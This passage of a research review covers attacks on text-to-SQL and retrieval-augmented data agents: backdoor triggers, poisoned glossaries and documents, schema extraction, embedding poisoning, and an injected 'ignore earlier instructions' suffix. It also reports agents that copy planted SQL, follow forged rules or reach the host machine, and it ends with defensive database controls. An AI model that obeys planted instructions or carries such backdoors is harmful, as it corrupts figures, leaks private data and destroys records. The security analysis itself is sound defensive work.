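The researchers planted these backdoors in six models trained on Spider, a standard collection of questions and SQL for many different databases. The models produced the harmful clause more than 99% of the time when a trigger was present. On clean questions, the share of queries that exactly matched the reference SQL fell by an average of 0.42 percentage points (the changes ranged from −1.68 to +0.70), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

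Nearly half the training examples in that experiment were poisoned, which would be hard to hide if others inspected the dataset. With one poisoned example for every hundred clean ones, one of the models still produced the clause 86.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the right kind of clause, even if the database could not run the query.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, set a stricter test in a project they call ToxicSQL. The SQL had to contain the harmful clause and also run. Their main experiments used small models, with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These are the results for one of them, T5-Base, with a double question mark as the trigger:

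| Clause added | Effect | Correct on clean questions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | None | 61.51% | Not applicable |
| Comment mark | Database ignores the query's conditions | 61.61% | 81.24% |
| Delay | Database waits before answering | 60.15% | 78.26% |
| Second statement | Deletes a table | 60.44% | 73.21% |
| Always-true condition | Returns every row | 61.12% | 68.19% |

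The best combination of trigger and clause reached a success rate of 85.81%. This is lower than TrojanSQL's figures, but the results can't be compared directly because the studies define success differently and used different amounts of poisoned data.

Adding only about 31 poisoned examples to a training set of 7,000 gave the comment attack a success rate of 79.41%. With about eight examples, the attack never worked. The model trained on 31 poisoned examples also scored lower on ordinary questions, dropping from 61.51% to 56.29%, so a company that could compare it with a clean version might have become suspicious.

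Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two poisoned models again on clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 80.32% to 77.57% on one and rose from 75.06% to 77.12% on the other. They also report that every malicious query passed the code-checking tools they tried. This result is less alarming given that two of the tools, SQLFluff and SQLLint, mainly look for bad style and syntax errors, which a query that deletes a table need not contain.

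The choice of trigger affects who can set off the attack. Lin and colleagues recommend punctuation because it looks natural, and they found no double question marks in their datasets. But those datasets contain tidy questions written for research, and impatient people often type two question marks. In a live chatbot the backdoor would probably go off by accident, which could harm the company and expose the tampering. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a database agent whose trigger is the everyday word "update", which makes the agent delete rows from the table it is updating, even when no attacker is present.

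### Triggers outside the question

In a retrieval-augmented system, an attacker can also deliver a trigger through retrieved text. If the shop had installed a backdoored model, someone who could edit the glossary might put the trigger in the definition of revenue, and it would enter the prompt whenever a colleague asked about revenue.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a tampered text-to-SQL model whose trigger is outside the question. TrojanSQL and ToxicSQL both put the trigger in the question. *RAGLeak* (2026) does too, using an emoji to trigger a tampered model in a system that answers questions from documents. Adding the emoji to a question left the top three retrieved documents unchanged in 80–86% of cases, so retrieval does little to disturb a trigger that the user types.

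A trigger may not work as well from a glossary as from a question, because a model that has only seen it inside questions may have learnt to react to it only there. Some triggers would have to be limited in this way. Lin and colleagues' alternatives include a colon, which follows nearly every heading in the shop's prompt. A model that reacted to colons anywhere would misbehave constantly, and its owner would soon discard it. A rare word would suit a glossary entry better.

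A tampered model may also be easier to attack without any trigger. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) compared a small model, Gemma-2B, before and after the researchers gave it a backdoor for leaking retrieved documents. On a set of medical questions, three ordinary prompt injections, none containing the trigger, succeeded in at most 1% of cases before the change and 16–19% afterwards. The poisoned training probably made the model more prone to repeat whatever it retrieved. It is unknown whether the same happens when the output is SQL.

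Another part of TrojanSQL is the closest anyone has come to testing a poisoned store of example pairs. Zhang and colleagues used an unmodified model, OpenAI's Codex, and put poisoned examples in its prompt, where a text-to-SQL system would put retrieved ones. The attack never worked without poisoned examples, but with up to 20 it succeeded in as many as 89% of cases. Accuracy on clean questions fell as the share of poisoned examples rose.

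The researchers assumed a dishonest service provider who writes the whole prompt. An employee who can only save example pairs is in a weaker position, because the system has to select their pairs over everyone else's for the prompt, and somebody still has to type the trigger. But such an employee has little need for a trigger. They could save a plausible question about revenue with SQL that counts refunds, and wait for the model to copy it.

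### Working out the schema from the SQL

Knowing the table names makes many of these attacks easier. Pedro and colleagues' attacker began by asking the chatbot for them, and neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex did anything to stop it from answering. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) studied how much an attacker can learn from the generated SQL alone. Their attacker can read the queries, which many products display so that analysts can check them, but can't open the database or see its schema.

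The attack has four steps:

1. Send the system 50 inputs, a mixture of random characters and questions about the structure of the database.
2. Give the replies to a second model, GPT-4, which guesses what the database is about and which tables and columns it has.
3. Have GPT-4 write 30 new questions to test and extend the guess, and send those too.
4. Have GPT-4 assemble a final schema from all the replies.

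In the shop's database, a query that joins `orders` to `customers` on `customer_id` would reveal two tables and at least one column. GPT-4 might then generate a question about the best-selling item to test whether there is also a table of products.

Klisura and Rios scored the result by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the real names the attacker found:

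F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the attacker guessed `customers`, `orders` and `products`, two of the three guesses would be right and the attacker would have found two of the shop's three tables, so *P*, *R* and F1 would all be 0.67. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A column guess counts only if it also names the right table. The researchers used Spider and BIRD, a newer collection meant to resemble real databases more closely.

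| Model under attack | Spider: tables | Spider: columns | BIRD: tables | BIRD: columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 0.994 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.497 |
| GPT-4 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.942 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 0.852 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.294 |
| T5-Large | 0.746 | 0.369 | 0.600 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4 with a protective prompt | 0.772 | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.234 |

The attacker recovered almost all table names from the better models, but column names on BIRD were much harder to get. When the attacker sent 300 initial inputs instead of 50, the column-name score for GPT-4 on BIRD rose from 0.352 to 0.601.

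The protective prompt in the last row instructed GPT-4 to refuse nonsense and questions about the schema. It worked well against crude attempts, cutting the table score for random characters alone on Spider from 0.652 to 0.014. It was much less effective against the full attack, because that includes sensible questions about students or orders, which the system can't answer without naming tables.

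These scores probably overstate the danger to a large company. The databases in Spider have about five tables on average and those in BIRD about seven, whereas a company may have hundreds. Both collections are also public, so their schemas may have been in some models' training data, which would make them easier to recover than private ones. The experiment also didn't include retrieval. If the system puts only the relevant tables into each prompt, a question about orders can't reveal the payroll tables, so the attacker has to ask about one subject after another.

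### What testing the SQL writer alone leaves out

The experiments on the SQL-writing model mostly measure how often it changes the SQL after reading a malicious text, not how often a system would retrieve that text or run the changed SQL. Pedro and colleagues planted their posting in a small table that the user's question was bound to search, and their chatbot's database account could run any statement. In a shop with a million tickets, most questions would not return the attacker's row, and a read-only account would have blocked the change of email address in every run.

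For the same reason, none of these studies measures how a planted entry affects the model when it appears alongside legitimate definitions, column comments and example pairs that may contradict it, as it would in a working system. Rows were the only stored text that Pedro and colleagues poisoned, but descriptions of the database can also do damage. In *Beyond Static Rules* (2026), an automated search rewrites the descriptions of three to five columns, without changing their names or meaning, to find wordings that lead the model to write wrong SQL.

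Finally, the studies test for damage that a program can easily detect and count, such as a deleted table, a leaked email address or an extra clause. A plausible query that returns a wrong figure, such as the one that added refunds to the shop's revenue, is harder to detect automatically.

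## Experiments with poisoned documents, metadata and retrieval

Text planted in a store can affect a query only if the system retrieves it and the model then acts on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. These conditions match the first two factors in the formula for a planted entry's chance of success. The experiments used systems that answer questions from documents and don't involve SQL, but a malicious glossary entry or example pair has to meet the same conditions.

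### Planting an answer among millions of texts

The two conditions can conflict. If an attacker plants an exact copy of a likely question, the system will almost certainly retrieve it, but the copy contains no false answer for the model to repeat. A paragraph of false information contains the answer but may rank below genuine texts. Zou and colleagues therefore began each planted text with the target question and added about 30 words, generated by GPT-4, supporting the false answer. To attack the shop, someone could write "How long do I have to return an order?" and add an invented announcement that the limit is now 90 days.

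The attacker in this experiment couldn't read the store or query the system. The researchers took 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections and planted five texts for each question. The system retrieved five texts at a time and passed them to Google's PaLM 2 model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, whose store held about 2.7 million genuine texts. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million texts) and 91% on MS-MARCO (8.8 million).

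The researchers also tried texts that were not designed to meet both conditions. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Share of the retrieved texts that were planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An order to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

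Joining the two parts made little difference on HotpotQA, where the system retrieved the false passages almost every time without any help.

These rates depend on the planted texts filling nearly all five places in the prompt. When the system retrieved more than five texts, the prompt included more genuine ones and the success rate fell. An attacker who can add only one definition of revenue to the shop's glossary has a harder task, since the official definition will probably be in the prompt too. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks, so an attacker may not need several texts.

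The attacker does not need to guess the user's exact words. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, success rates fell only to 87%, 93% and 79%. The attack was weaker against an agent that could search several times before answering, succeeding 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. This may be because later searches brought in genuine texts.

### Tampering with the question as well

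An attacker using this method still has to choose the target questions in advance. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by also letting the attacker alter users' questions. The attacker plants five passages about one question of their choice and adds a short suffix to every question that users send. A compromised browser plugin or a server that forwards the questions could add the suffix.

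The suffix contains text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and answer the attacker's question, followed by that question. With the suffix added, the user's question is closer in meaning to the planted passages, so the system is more likely to retrieve them. The model also has an instruction to answer from them. A user who asks about delivery times may get a false answer about something else.

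The researchers compared this with the *PoisonedRAG* method on eight models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among them:

| Collection | Poisoned passages only | Passages and suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80–100% | 96–100% |
| HotpotQA | 90–100% | 97–100% |
| MS-MARCO | 77–94% | 89–99% |

The gain from the suffix is hard to interpret. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the combined attack with a single target question and false answer for each collection, but tested poisoning alone with a different pair for every question. Some of the gain may therefore come from an easy target. They also mention models on which the combined attack did worse than poisoning alone, but do not include them in the main comparison.

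Their tests of the separate parts are more useful. With the suffix but no retrieval, none of three models answered on the attacker's topic on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO. When a system with a clean store received the same altered questions, the result depended on the model. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered on the attacker's topic 90% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B only 2%. This test used a looser measure, which counted any answer containing a keyword from the attacker's question. The test shows that tampering with a question can change what the system retrieves, and therefore the subject of its answer, even when every stored text is genuine.

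Wang, Liu and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages. On MS-MARCO, one passage succeeded about 30% of the time and five succeeded more than 90%. On the other two collections, two passages were enough for a success rate above 95%. Genuine passages could weaken the attack. When the system retrieved ten passages instead of five on MS-MARCO, the success rate against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 97% to 82%.

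The combined attack is a less likely threat to a text-to-SQL system than these rates suggest, because someone who can rewrite every question could ask for harmful SQL directly, without planting anything. The experiment is useful here mainly because the researchers removed one part of the attack at a time and recorded which passages the system retrieved.

### Vectors that match almost any question

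*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Black-Hole" attack, which exploits the geometry of embeddings so that an attacker can get a text retrieved without knowing or altering the questions.

Embeddings can be modelled as points scattered independently at random around a centre. If their average squared distance from the centre is *V*, the average squared distance between two of them is 2*V*, because the difference between two independent points has twice the variance of one. From any given point, another point is therefore typically about √2, or 1.41, times as far away as the centre. In two dimensions there are many exceptions, because some points happen to lie close together, but in hundreds of dimensions distances bunch tightly around their averages and exceptions are rare. A vector placed at the centre is then closer to most points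 than any other point is.

Real embeddings cluster by topic, which makes vectors planted at a single centre less effective. Li and colleagues therefore divided the store into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each. When the planted vectors equalled 1% of the store, at least one appeared in the top ten results for 46–95% of questions, depending on the collection, the embedding model and the search method.

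A planted vector can appear in the top ten without the model using its text. When planted vectors did appear, the highest-ranked one was between third and seventh on average, so a system that retrieves only the top two glossary entries would often miss it. The attack did damage the final answers in a separate test on HotpotQA, where a question-answering system's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0.

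The geometric argument is convincing, and experiments on real embeddings confirmed it. But the attacker has to insert a raw vector and attach unrelated text to it. An ordinary glossary form does not allow this, because the product computes the embedding from the submitted text. The attack is more realistic if a company downloads a public dataset with precomputed embeddings. The attack also needs many entries, since 1% of a store with a million texts is 10,000. Trend Micro's Pandora, whose embeddings represented only a post's title, had a milder version of the same weakness.

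### Fourteen attacks on six data agents

None of these experiments included a database query. Wang and colleagues, in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested systems that read stored text and also run SQL. They began with eight vulnerabilities, which they sorted by the stage of the agent's work:

- **Reading data.** The agent has no rule for choosing between conflicting sources, and it doesn't check where content came from.
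- **Running queries.** Nothing reliably limits the cost of one query or the number of queries in a chain. SQL and Python can also give different results for the same calculation.
- **Enforcing rules.** The agent may lose track of its rules in a long session. It may connect through an account with too many privileges. Nobody keeps track of what a series of permitted answers reveals when someone combines them.

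From these they derived 14 attack techniques. For each technique, a language model wrote five versions of the attack and adapted each to five databases, using real table and column names. This produced 25 payloads (attack texts or sequences of requests) per technique, or 350 in all.

The researchers ran the 350 payloads on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks' Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. BigQuery's agent supports only SQL, so they ran only 275 of the payloads on it. They then repeated all 350 on DB-GPT with three other language models, for a total of 3,075 tests (5 × 350 + 275 + 3 × 350).

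The attacks had three possible goals, each with its own test of success:

| Goal | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Hijack the agent | It has any unauthorised effect, even within a single answer |
| Mislead the user | The reported figure is within 10% of the attacker's target |
| Drain resources | The task takes more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless one on the same database |

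Half of the techniques rely on text that the attacker has planted in data or documents, and the other half on requests that a malicious user types. Only the first half is directly relevant to the danger of letting stored text influence a query.

| Goal | Technique | Attacker's text | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | SQL hidden in data | Planted | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
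| | Program code hidden in data | Planted | 0% | Not tested | 16–68% |
| | False claim of access rights | Planted | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
| | Long session that crowds out the rules | Typed | 0% | 24% | 0–64% |
| | User combines permitted results | Typed | 0% | 12% | 8–44% |
| | Agent combines permitted results | Typed | 4% | 12% | 20–40% |
| Mislead | False facts in fields and comments | Planted | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
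| | False content converted from an uploaded file | Planted | 44% | Not tested | 8–76% |
| | False rule in a document | Planted | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| | Forged policy document | Planted | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |
| Drain | One very costly query | Typed | 24% | 12% | 4–60% |
| | Reconciling SQL with Python | Typed | 40% | Not tested | 12–20% |
| | Many unpromising leads | Typed | 76% | 16% | 4–68% |
| | Circular search | Typed | 80% | 0% | 0–56% |

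Every system had at least five of the eight vulnerabilities. The low end of the open-source range can be misleading because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database. In many tests it reported a figure of zero, which counted as resisting the attack.

### SQL hidden in data

In the attack closest to classical SQL injection, the attacker plants a fragment of SQL in a table cell or a column comment. The agent reads the fragment while working on a user's request, and the model copies it into the next query. This worked in 24–48% of attempts on DB-GPT, depending on the language model, in 24% on BigQuery, and never on Databricks or DeepAnalyze.

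Most hijacking attempts failed on Databricks, and in many of those cases the agent cited a security or product policy. This suggests the model often detected the attack and refused, although the researchers could not inspect the service's internal controls.

Across the four open-source agents, 8–19% of all hijacking attempts affected later turns of the session. On DataInterpreter, 9.3% of attempts reached the host machine, the network, or files outside the agent's workspace. DB-GPT runs code in an isolated container, and no attempt there got outside it. These figures cover all six hijacking techniques, so they do not measure how far the planted SQL alone could spread.

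### Documents that contradict the database

The false rules in documents did far more damage on the commercial services. One planted rule, for example, was to multiply all revenue by 1.5, which contradicts the comment on the revenue column.

In the shop, the correct revenue for the north last quarter is £62.00. A planted note with the same rule could lead the model to write this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total) * 1.5 AS revenue
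FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.city IN ('Leeds', 'Manchester', 'Newcastle')
  AND o.status = 'shipped'
  AND o.ordered_on >= '2026-01-01'
  AND o.ordered_on < '2026-04-01';
```

The database would return £93.00. The query reads only permitted tables and changes nothing. Multiplying a total is normal in business SQL, for example to add tax or convert a currency, so the query resembles many legitimate ones.

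Attacks of this kind succeeded in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. A related technique, which used a forged policy document that looked newer or more complete than the real one, succeeded in 80% and 88% respectively. Neither requires the model to do anything it would detect as forbidden, which may explain why Databricks resisted the hijacking attempts much better than these attacks.

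The choice of language model also made a large difference. These are the results for the four models on DB-GPT:

| Technique | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL hidden in data | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| False rule in a document | 12% | 12% | 8% | 52% |
| Forged policy document | 44% | 28% | 28% | 36% |
| False facts in fields and comments | 8% | 8% | 8% | 16% |

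DeepSeek-V3.2 was by far the most likely of the four models to follow a false rule. The other three did so in at most 12% of attempts, far below the rates on the commercial services. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was also among the least likely to copy planted SQL, so a company that changes its model to stop one attack may make another more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents have no universal preference for documents over database content, and that the outcome depends on both the model and how developers build the system around it.

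Models also have trouble with conflicting sources when nobody is attacking them. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (August 2026) gave models a series of numbers and a written summary that supported opposite predictions. The models followed the more recent source more consistently than explicit reliability labels. That would help an attacker, who can easily put a recent date on a forged policy but may find it harder to get a genuine mark of approval.

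A developer can't reliably find out which source a model will follow by asking it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on tables that gave conflicting facts and named different sources, such as a civil registry and social media users. The researchers also asked each model directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model named one source as more credible but had favored the other when answering questions.

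### Metadata that the agent never read

False facts in database fields, schema comments and descriptions succeeded much less often than false rules in documents. They worked in 24% of attempts on Databricks, 8% on BigQuery and 8–16% on DB-GPT. Wang and colleagues explain that these attacks often failed because the agents didn't reliably retrieve the fields during ordinary analysis. In those cases the planted text never reached the model, so the low rates are weak evidence of how a model would respond to it.

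The same text could be more dangerous in a system that always puts column comments into the prompt. SQLBot's glossary entries, for instance, were meant to be retrieved. Improving retrieval so that more of the company's definitions reach the model may make the SQL more accurate, but it may also give a poisoned definition more chances to take effect.

An attacker can also move false content to a place where the agent is more likely to find it. In one attack, the agent was made to convert an uploaded file and add it to the company's data. This succeeded in 44% of attempts on Databricks and 20% on DB-GPT, and on each platform the rate was the same for all four models. The comparison with planted comments is only suggestive because the steps differ, but both results fit the idea that getting false content into the prompt is a large part of the attacker's difficulty.

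### Private values from permitted totals

Some attacks need no planted text and no forbidden query. Suppose the shop's managers may see totals for groups of customers but not what any one customer has spent. Customer 3 is the only one in Bristol. An employee asks for the total value of all orders, then for the total outside Bristol:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders;

SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o
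JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.city != 'Bristol';
```

The answers are £137.50 and £77.50. The difference, £60.00, is what customer 3 spent. A check applied to each query separately would approve both, because each returns a total for several customers.

Wang and colleagues tested two forms of this attack. In one, the user worked out the sequence of queries. The attack succeeded in 12% of attempts on BigQuery and none on Databricks. In the other, the user gave the agent a single broad task, and the agent planned the queries and combined the results. This form also succeeded in 12% of attempts on BigQuery, and once in 25 attempts on Databricks.

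Any analyst with access to the totals could do the same arithmetic by hand, but an agent makes the attack easier for someone who would not have thought of the right queries. It could also reveal a private value by accident if a question about regional differences left only one customer in a group.

### Queries that cost too much

The simplest way to exhaust a system's resources is to request a comparison that requires an enormous join. On LAMBDA, such requests took on average 46 times as long as a normal task, and eight ran past the 30-minute limit. One query joined every row of a 13.8-million-row table to every row of another, which would produce about 190 trillion combinations. LAMBDA could not cancel a running query, so the agent stopped responding.

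Other attacks make the agent take many small steps. In one, the attacker asks it to calculate a defect rate in both SQL and Python and make sure the results match. If 37 of 1,000 items are defective, some databases treat 37/1000 as whole-number division and return 0, while Python returns 0.037. An agent that doesn't recognise the cause may repeat the calculation many times. In another, the attacker tells the agent to keep refining a search until it has missed nothing, without giving a rule for when to stop.

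All four draining techniques in the experiment began with a typed request. Wang and colleagues point out that planted data could have a similar effect, because the work a join requires depends on how often the same value appears on each side. If 10,000 rows in one table share a placeholder value with 10,000 rows in another, joining them on that column produces 100 million rows from those entries alone. An outsider who can submit many records might therefore slow down someone else's harmless query without writing any instructions. The experiment did not measure how often this would work.

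### How precise the percentages are

Each percentage for a technique on one system comes from 25 payloads, so a single success adds four points. The 24% for planted SQL on BigQuery is six successes. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 43% for that result and about 30% to 67% for the 48% on GPT-5.2. These intervals overlap, so the results don't establish which model is safer against this attack. The 0% on Databricks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

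The real uncertainty is larger, because the 25 payloads are five versions of an attack, each used on five databases. A version that works on a model with one database may work with all five. The difference between 8% and 80% is too large for this to explain, but a difference of two or three successes means little.

Unlike Pedro and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not change their payloads once testing began. An attacker who could revise failed payloads might therefore do better than these rates suggest.

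The test for misleading answers can count an agent as misled when it wasn't, because it compares the reported figure with the attacker's target and not with the truth. If a planted rule would raise revenue by only 5%, an agent that ignored the rule would still be within 10% of the target and count as misled. The researchers also checked stricter limits on the open-source agents, and the main finding held on DeepAnalyze and DB-GPT. When the figure had to be within 1% of the target, the rate of misleading answers from false rules stayed at 100% on DeepAnalyze and fell from 52% to 44% on DB-GPT, but it fell from 16% to 4% on LAMBDA.

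The commercial results need more caution. BigQuery normally extracts a file's contents before its agent uses them, but the researchers gave the agent the planted evidence as plain text. Its rates of 84% and 88% therefore measure how the agent responded to false evidence it had already received. In everyday use, the evidence would first have to survive extraction. The rates for draining attacks on both services are harder still to interpret. An attack succeeds if it uses more than five times the normal resources, measured in tokens or running time, but Wang and colleagues write that the two services do not expose the data needed to calculate these ratios. It is unclear how they decided which attacks had succeeded.

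Both commercial services were tested in May 2026 and may have changed since. Stronger language models have also appeared, but nobody appears to have published tests of the 14 attacks on them. The four-model comparison doesn't support a simple prediction of how they would perform, because the most resistant model varied from attack to attack.

### Isolating the effect of the combination

Wang and colleagues show that attacks succeed on systems that join stored text to SQL, but they did not test an agent that could only read the documents or one that could only query the database. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the danger comes from combining the two abilities.

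The misleading attacks may not have changed the SQL. An agent that follows the rule about multiplying revenue by 1.5 could put the multiplication in the query, or it could run the correct query, get £62.00, and multiply the result when it writes the answer. The user sees £93.00 in both cases, and the test counts both as a success. Only the first case uses the document-to-SQL path, since the second could happen in a system whose SQL writer never receives a document.

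A better experiment would use the same model, database, questions and false rule in five versions of the shop's assistant:

| Version | Where the false rule is | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only, with the orders supplied as text | In the document store | How often the rule changes an answer without SQL |
| SQL only | In the user's question | How often the model puts the rule into a query |
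| Joined, clean store | Nowhere | How often the system makes a similar error by itself |
| Joined, poisoned store | In the document store | How often the whole attack works |
| Joined, no search | Placed directly in the prompt | How often the attack works once retrieval has succeeded |

The difference between the last two versions would measure how much protection imperfect retrieval provides. Comparing the no-search version with the SQL-only version would show whether a rule has more influence in a retrieved document or in a user's question. The clean version matters because a model can miscalculate revenue without an attacker.

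For each attempt, the researchers would need to record whether the system retrieved the planted text, whether the SQL changed, and whether the database ran it. They would also need about 62 independent attempts for each version, roughly two and a half times as many as Wang and colleagues had for each technique, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 24% and 48%.

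Wang and colleagues have released the full transcripts for the four open-source agents, including the code the agents generated, and these may contain part of the answer. Someone could count how many false figures in the successful misleading attacks came from a changed query and how many came from a correct query with a false explanation added afterwards.

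## Restricting the generated SQL and the database account

An attack on the data reaches the database as an ordinary SQL statement, no matter how the attacker influences the model. A program can check or change that statement before it runs, and the database can refuse it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, lists parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation as countermeasures. Parameterised queries help little here because the model writes the structure of the query as well as the values.

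Three attacks on the shop show what the other controls can do. Suppose the shop has grown and its true revenue last quarter was £200,000.

| Attack | How it starts | SQL the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A support ticket contains an instruction to erase all orders | `DELETE FROM orders;` |
| Email theft | A customer asks the shop's chatbot for everyone's address | `SELECT email FROM customers;` |
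| False revenue | Tom adds "multiply by 1.5" to the glossary entry for revenue | `SELECT SUM(total) * 1.5 FROM orders WHERE ...` |

In the last case, a sales manager asks for last quarter's revenue and the assistant answers £300,000.

### Checking the statement before it runs

A statement filter parses the SQL into a tree, which shows the type of statement and every table, column and function in it. The filter then compares these with a list of what the application allows. Searching the text for dangerous words is a poor substitute, because a search for "delete" would reject a harmless query on a column called `deleted_at` but miss `TRUNCATE orders`, which deletes every row in the table.

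A filter that allows only SELECT statements stops the deletion but lets the email query through. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend a list of permitted tables and columns. That list wouldn't stop the email query if customers use the chatbot to look up their own details, because it would then have to include the email column.

Column lists need careful handling because `SELECT *` selects every column without naming any. Datafi's *Query-Level Security*, part of the manual for a data-access product, describes expanding the asterisk into the full column list and rejecting the query if it includes a column the user isn't allowed to read.

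The filter must also restrict functions because, as Langroid's developers found, a SELECT can call one that reads files. Its parser must interpret SQL exactly as the database does, or the filter could allow a harmful statement that it misread as harmless.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) applies the access check while the model writes the query. In constrained decoding, a program removes forbidden tokens from the model's choices at each step, so the model can't write the name of a prohibited column. This requires control over token selection, which companies that use a hosted model often lack.

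### Taking away the right to write

With a read-only account, the database itself enforces the ban on changes:

```sql
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO assistant;
```

This login has read-only access to two tables, so PostgreSQL rejects the deletion even if a bug in the statement filter lets it through. Supabase began encouraging read-only connections for similar reasons.

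Some systems use a read-only mode instead. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a text-to-PostgreSQL system whose database driver puts each connection into this mode. The mode is far more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, but withholding write privileges is safer, because the login may still have them and PostgreSQL lets such a login turn the mode off with another SQL statement. Pedro and colleagues mention catalogued flaws that let attackers get past supposedly read-only SQL tools.

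A read-only account works only if the assistant never needs to write data. If customers can use the chatbot to correct their city, the account needs the UPDATE privilege on that column, which an attacker can misuse. PostgreSQL also lets developers create functions that run with their owner's privileges, so a SELECT from a read-only account can still change data by calling one.

### Running the query as the user

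The email query only reads data, so the database can stop it only by checking which customer is asking. An instruction in the prompt can't reliably establish the customer's identity, since an attacker on Pedro and colleagues' job board only had to claim to be somebody else.

The identity has to come from the application's own login process. A separate database login for each person works for a few dozen employees but is impractical for thousands of customers. Many applications therefore keep the service account and put the customer's number in a session setting, which the row-level policy compares with each row. However, the model's SQL runs in the same session, and a SELECT can call the PostgreSQL function that changes such settings, so an attacker might be able to switch to another customer's number.

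Google Cloud offers restricted views that avoid this problem. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. Following the pattern in Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views*, the shop could create this one:

```sql
CREATE VIEW my_details WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT id, name, email, city
FROM customers
WHERE id = $@customer_id;
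```

The application sends the database the model's SQL and, separately, the logged-in customer's number, which limits the view to that customer's row. The number is trusted and the SQL is not, which is the reverse of the usual parameterised query, where the developer writes the SQL and the user supplies the value.

The login that runs the query should have access to the view but not to the `customers` table. The database rejects SET statements and calls to the view again with a different number. By default it blocks EXPLAIN, which shows how the database plans to run a query and could indirectly reveal hidden data.

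Without the `security_barrier` option, the database might run a function from the model's query on other customers' rows before applying the view's condition. The function could then reveal the contents of those rows, for example in an error message.

According to Google Cloud's *parameterized secure views*, the restriction holds no matter how users phrase their questions. It also applies when a user asks an honest question and the model writes too broad a query.

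These controls can leave users without an answer. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee but has no right to read employee records. The database protects the records by rejecting the query, but the analyst doesn't learn whether there was a permitted way to answer the question.

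Fei and Yang built 21,502 test cases from 53 databases to measure how well models write SQL within access limits. Many models that did well on ordinary tests often wrote forbidden queries, even with the access rules in the prompt. Some followed the rules in their reasoning and then broke them in the final SQL. Fei and Yang therefore want models to get better at respecting permissions, but they leave enforcement to the database. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out that most developers of text-to-SQL models focus on correct SQL and assume that database permissions will handle the rest.

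Row-level rules can also produce misleading answers. If an employee who is allowed to see only northern orders asks for total revenue, the query will return the northern total, with no error or warning that the rest is missing.

### Rewriting the query

Query rewriting gives similar protection in the application, before the SQL reaches the database. A parser finds each mention of a protected table and replaces it with a smaller query that selects only the permitted rows. In Pedro and colleagues' example, user 5 tries to get everyone's email address, and the model writes:

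```sql
SELECT email FROM users
```

The rewriter changes this to:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
    SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The inner query returns only user 5's row, so the attacker gets their own address. Claiming to be someone else doesn't change the result, because the application, not the model, supplies the user number.

Rewriting works even on databases without row-level security, but the developer has to list every protected table and its condition, and the parser has to find every reference to those tables. If the shop later creates a view that includes customers' email addresses and nobody adds it to the list, anyone using the assistant can read all the addresses.

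Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, extends rewriting to rules about how a query may combine rows. The shop might let an analyst use all its orders but not see a total that comes from only a few customers. Ordinary privileges can't express this rule, because they cover access to the rows and not what a query does with them. In Summers's policy language, the shop could write:

```
SOURCE orders
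CONSTRAINT COUNT(distinct orders.customer_id) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

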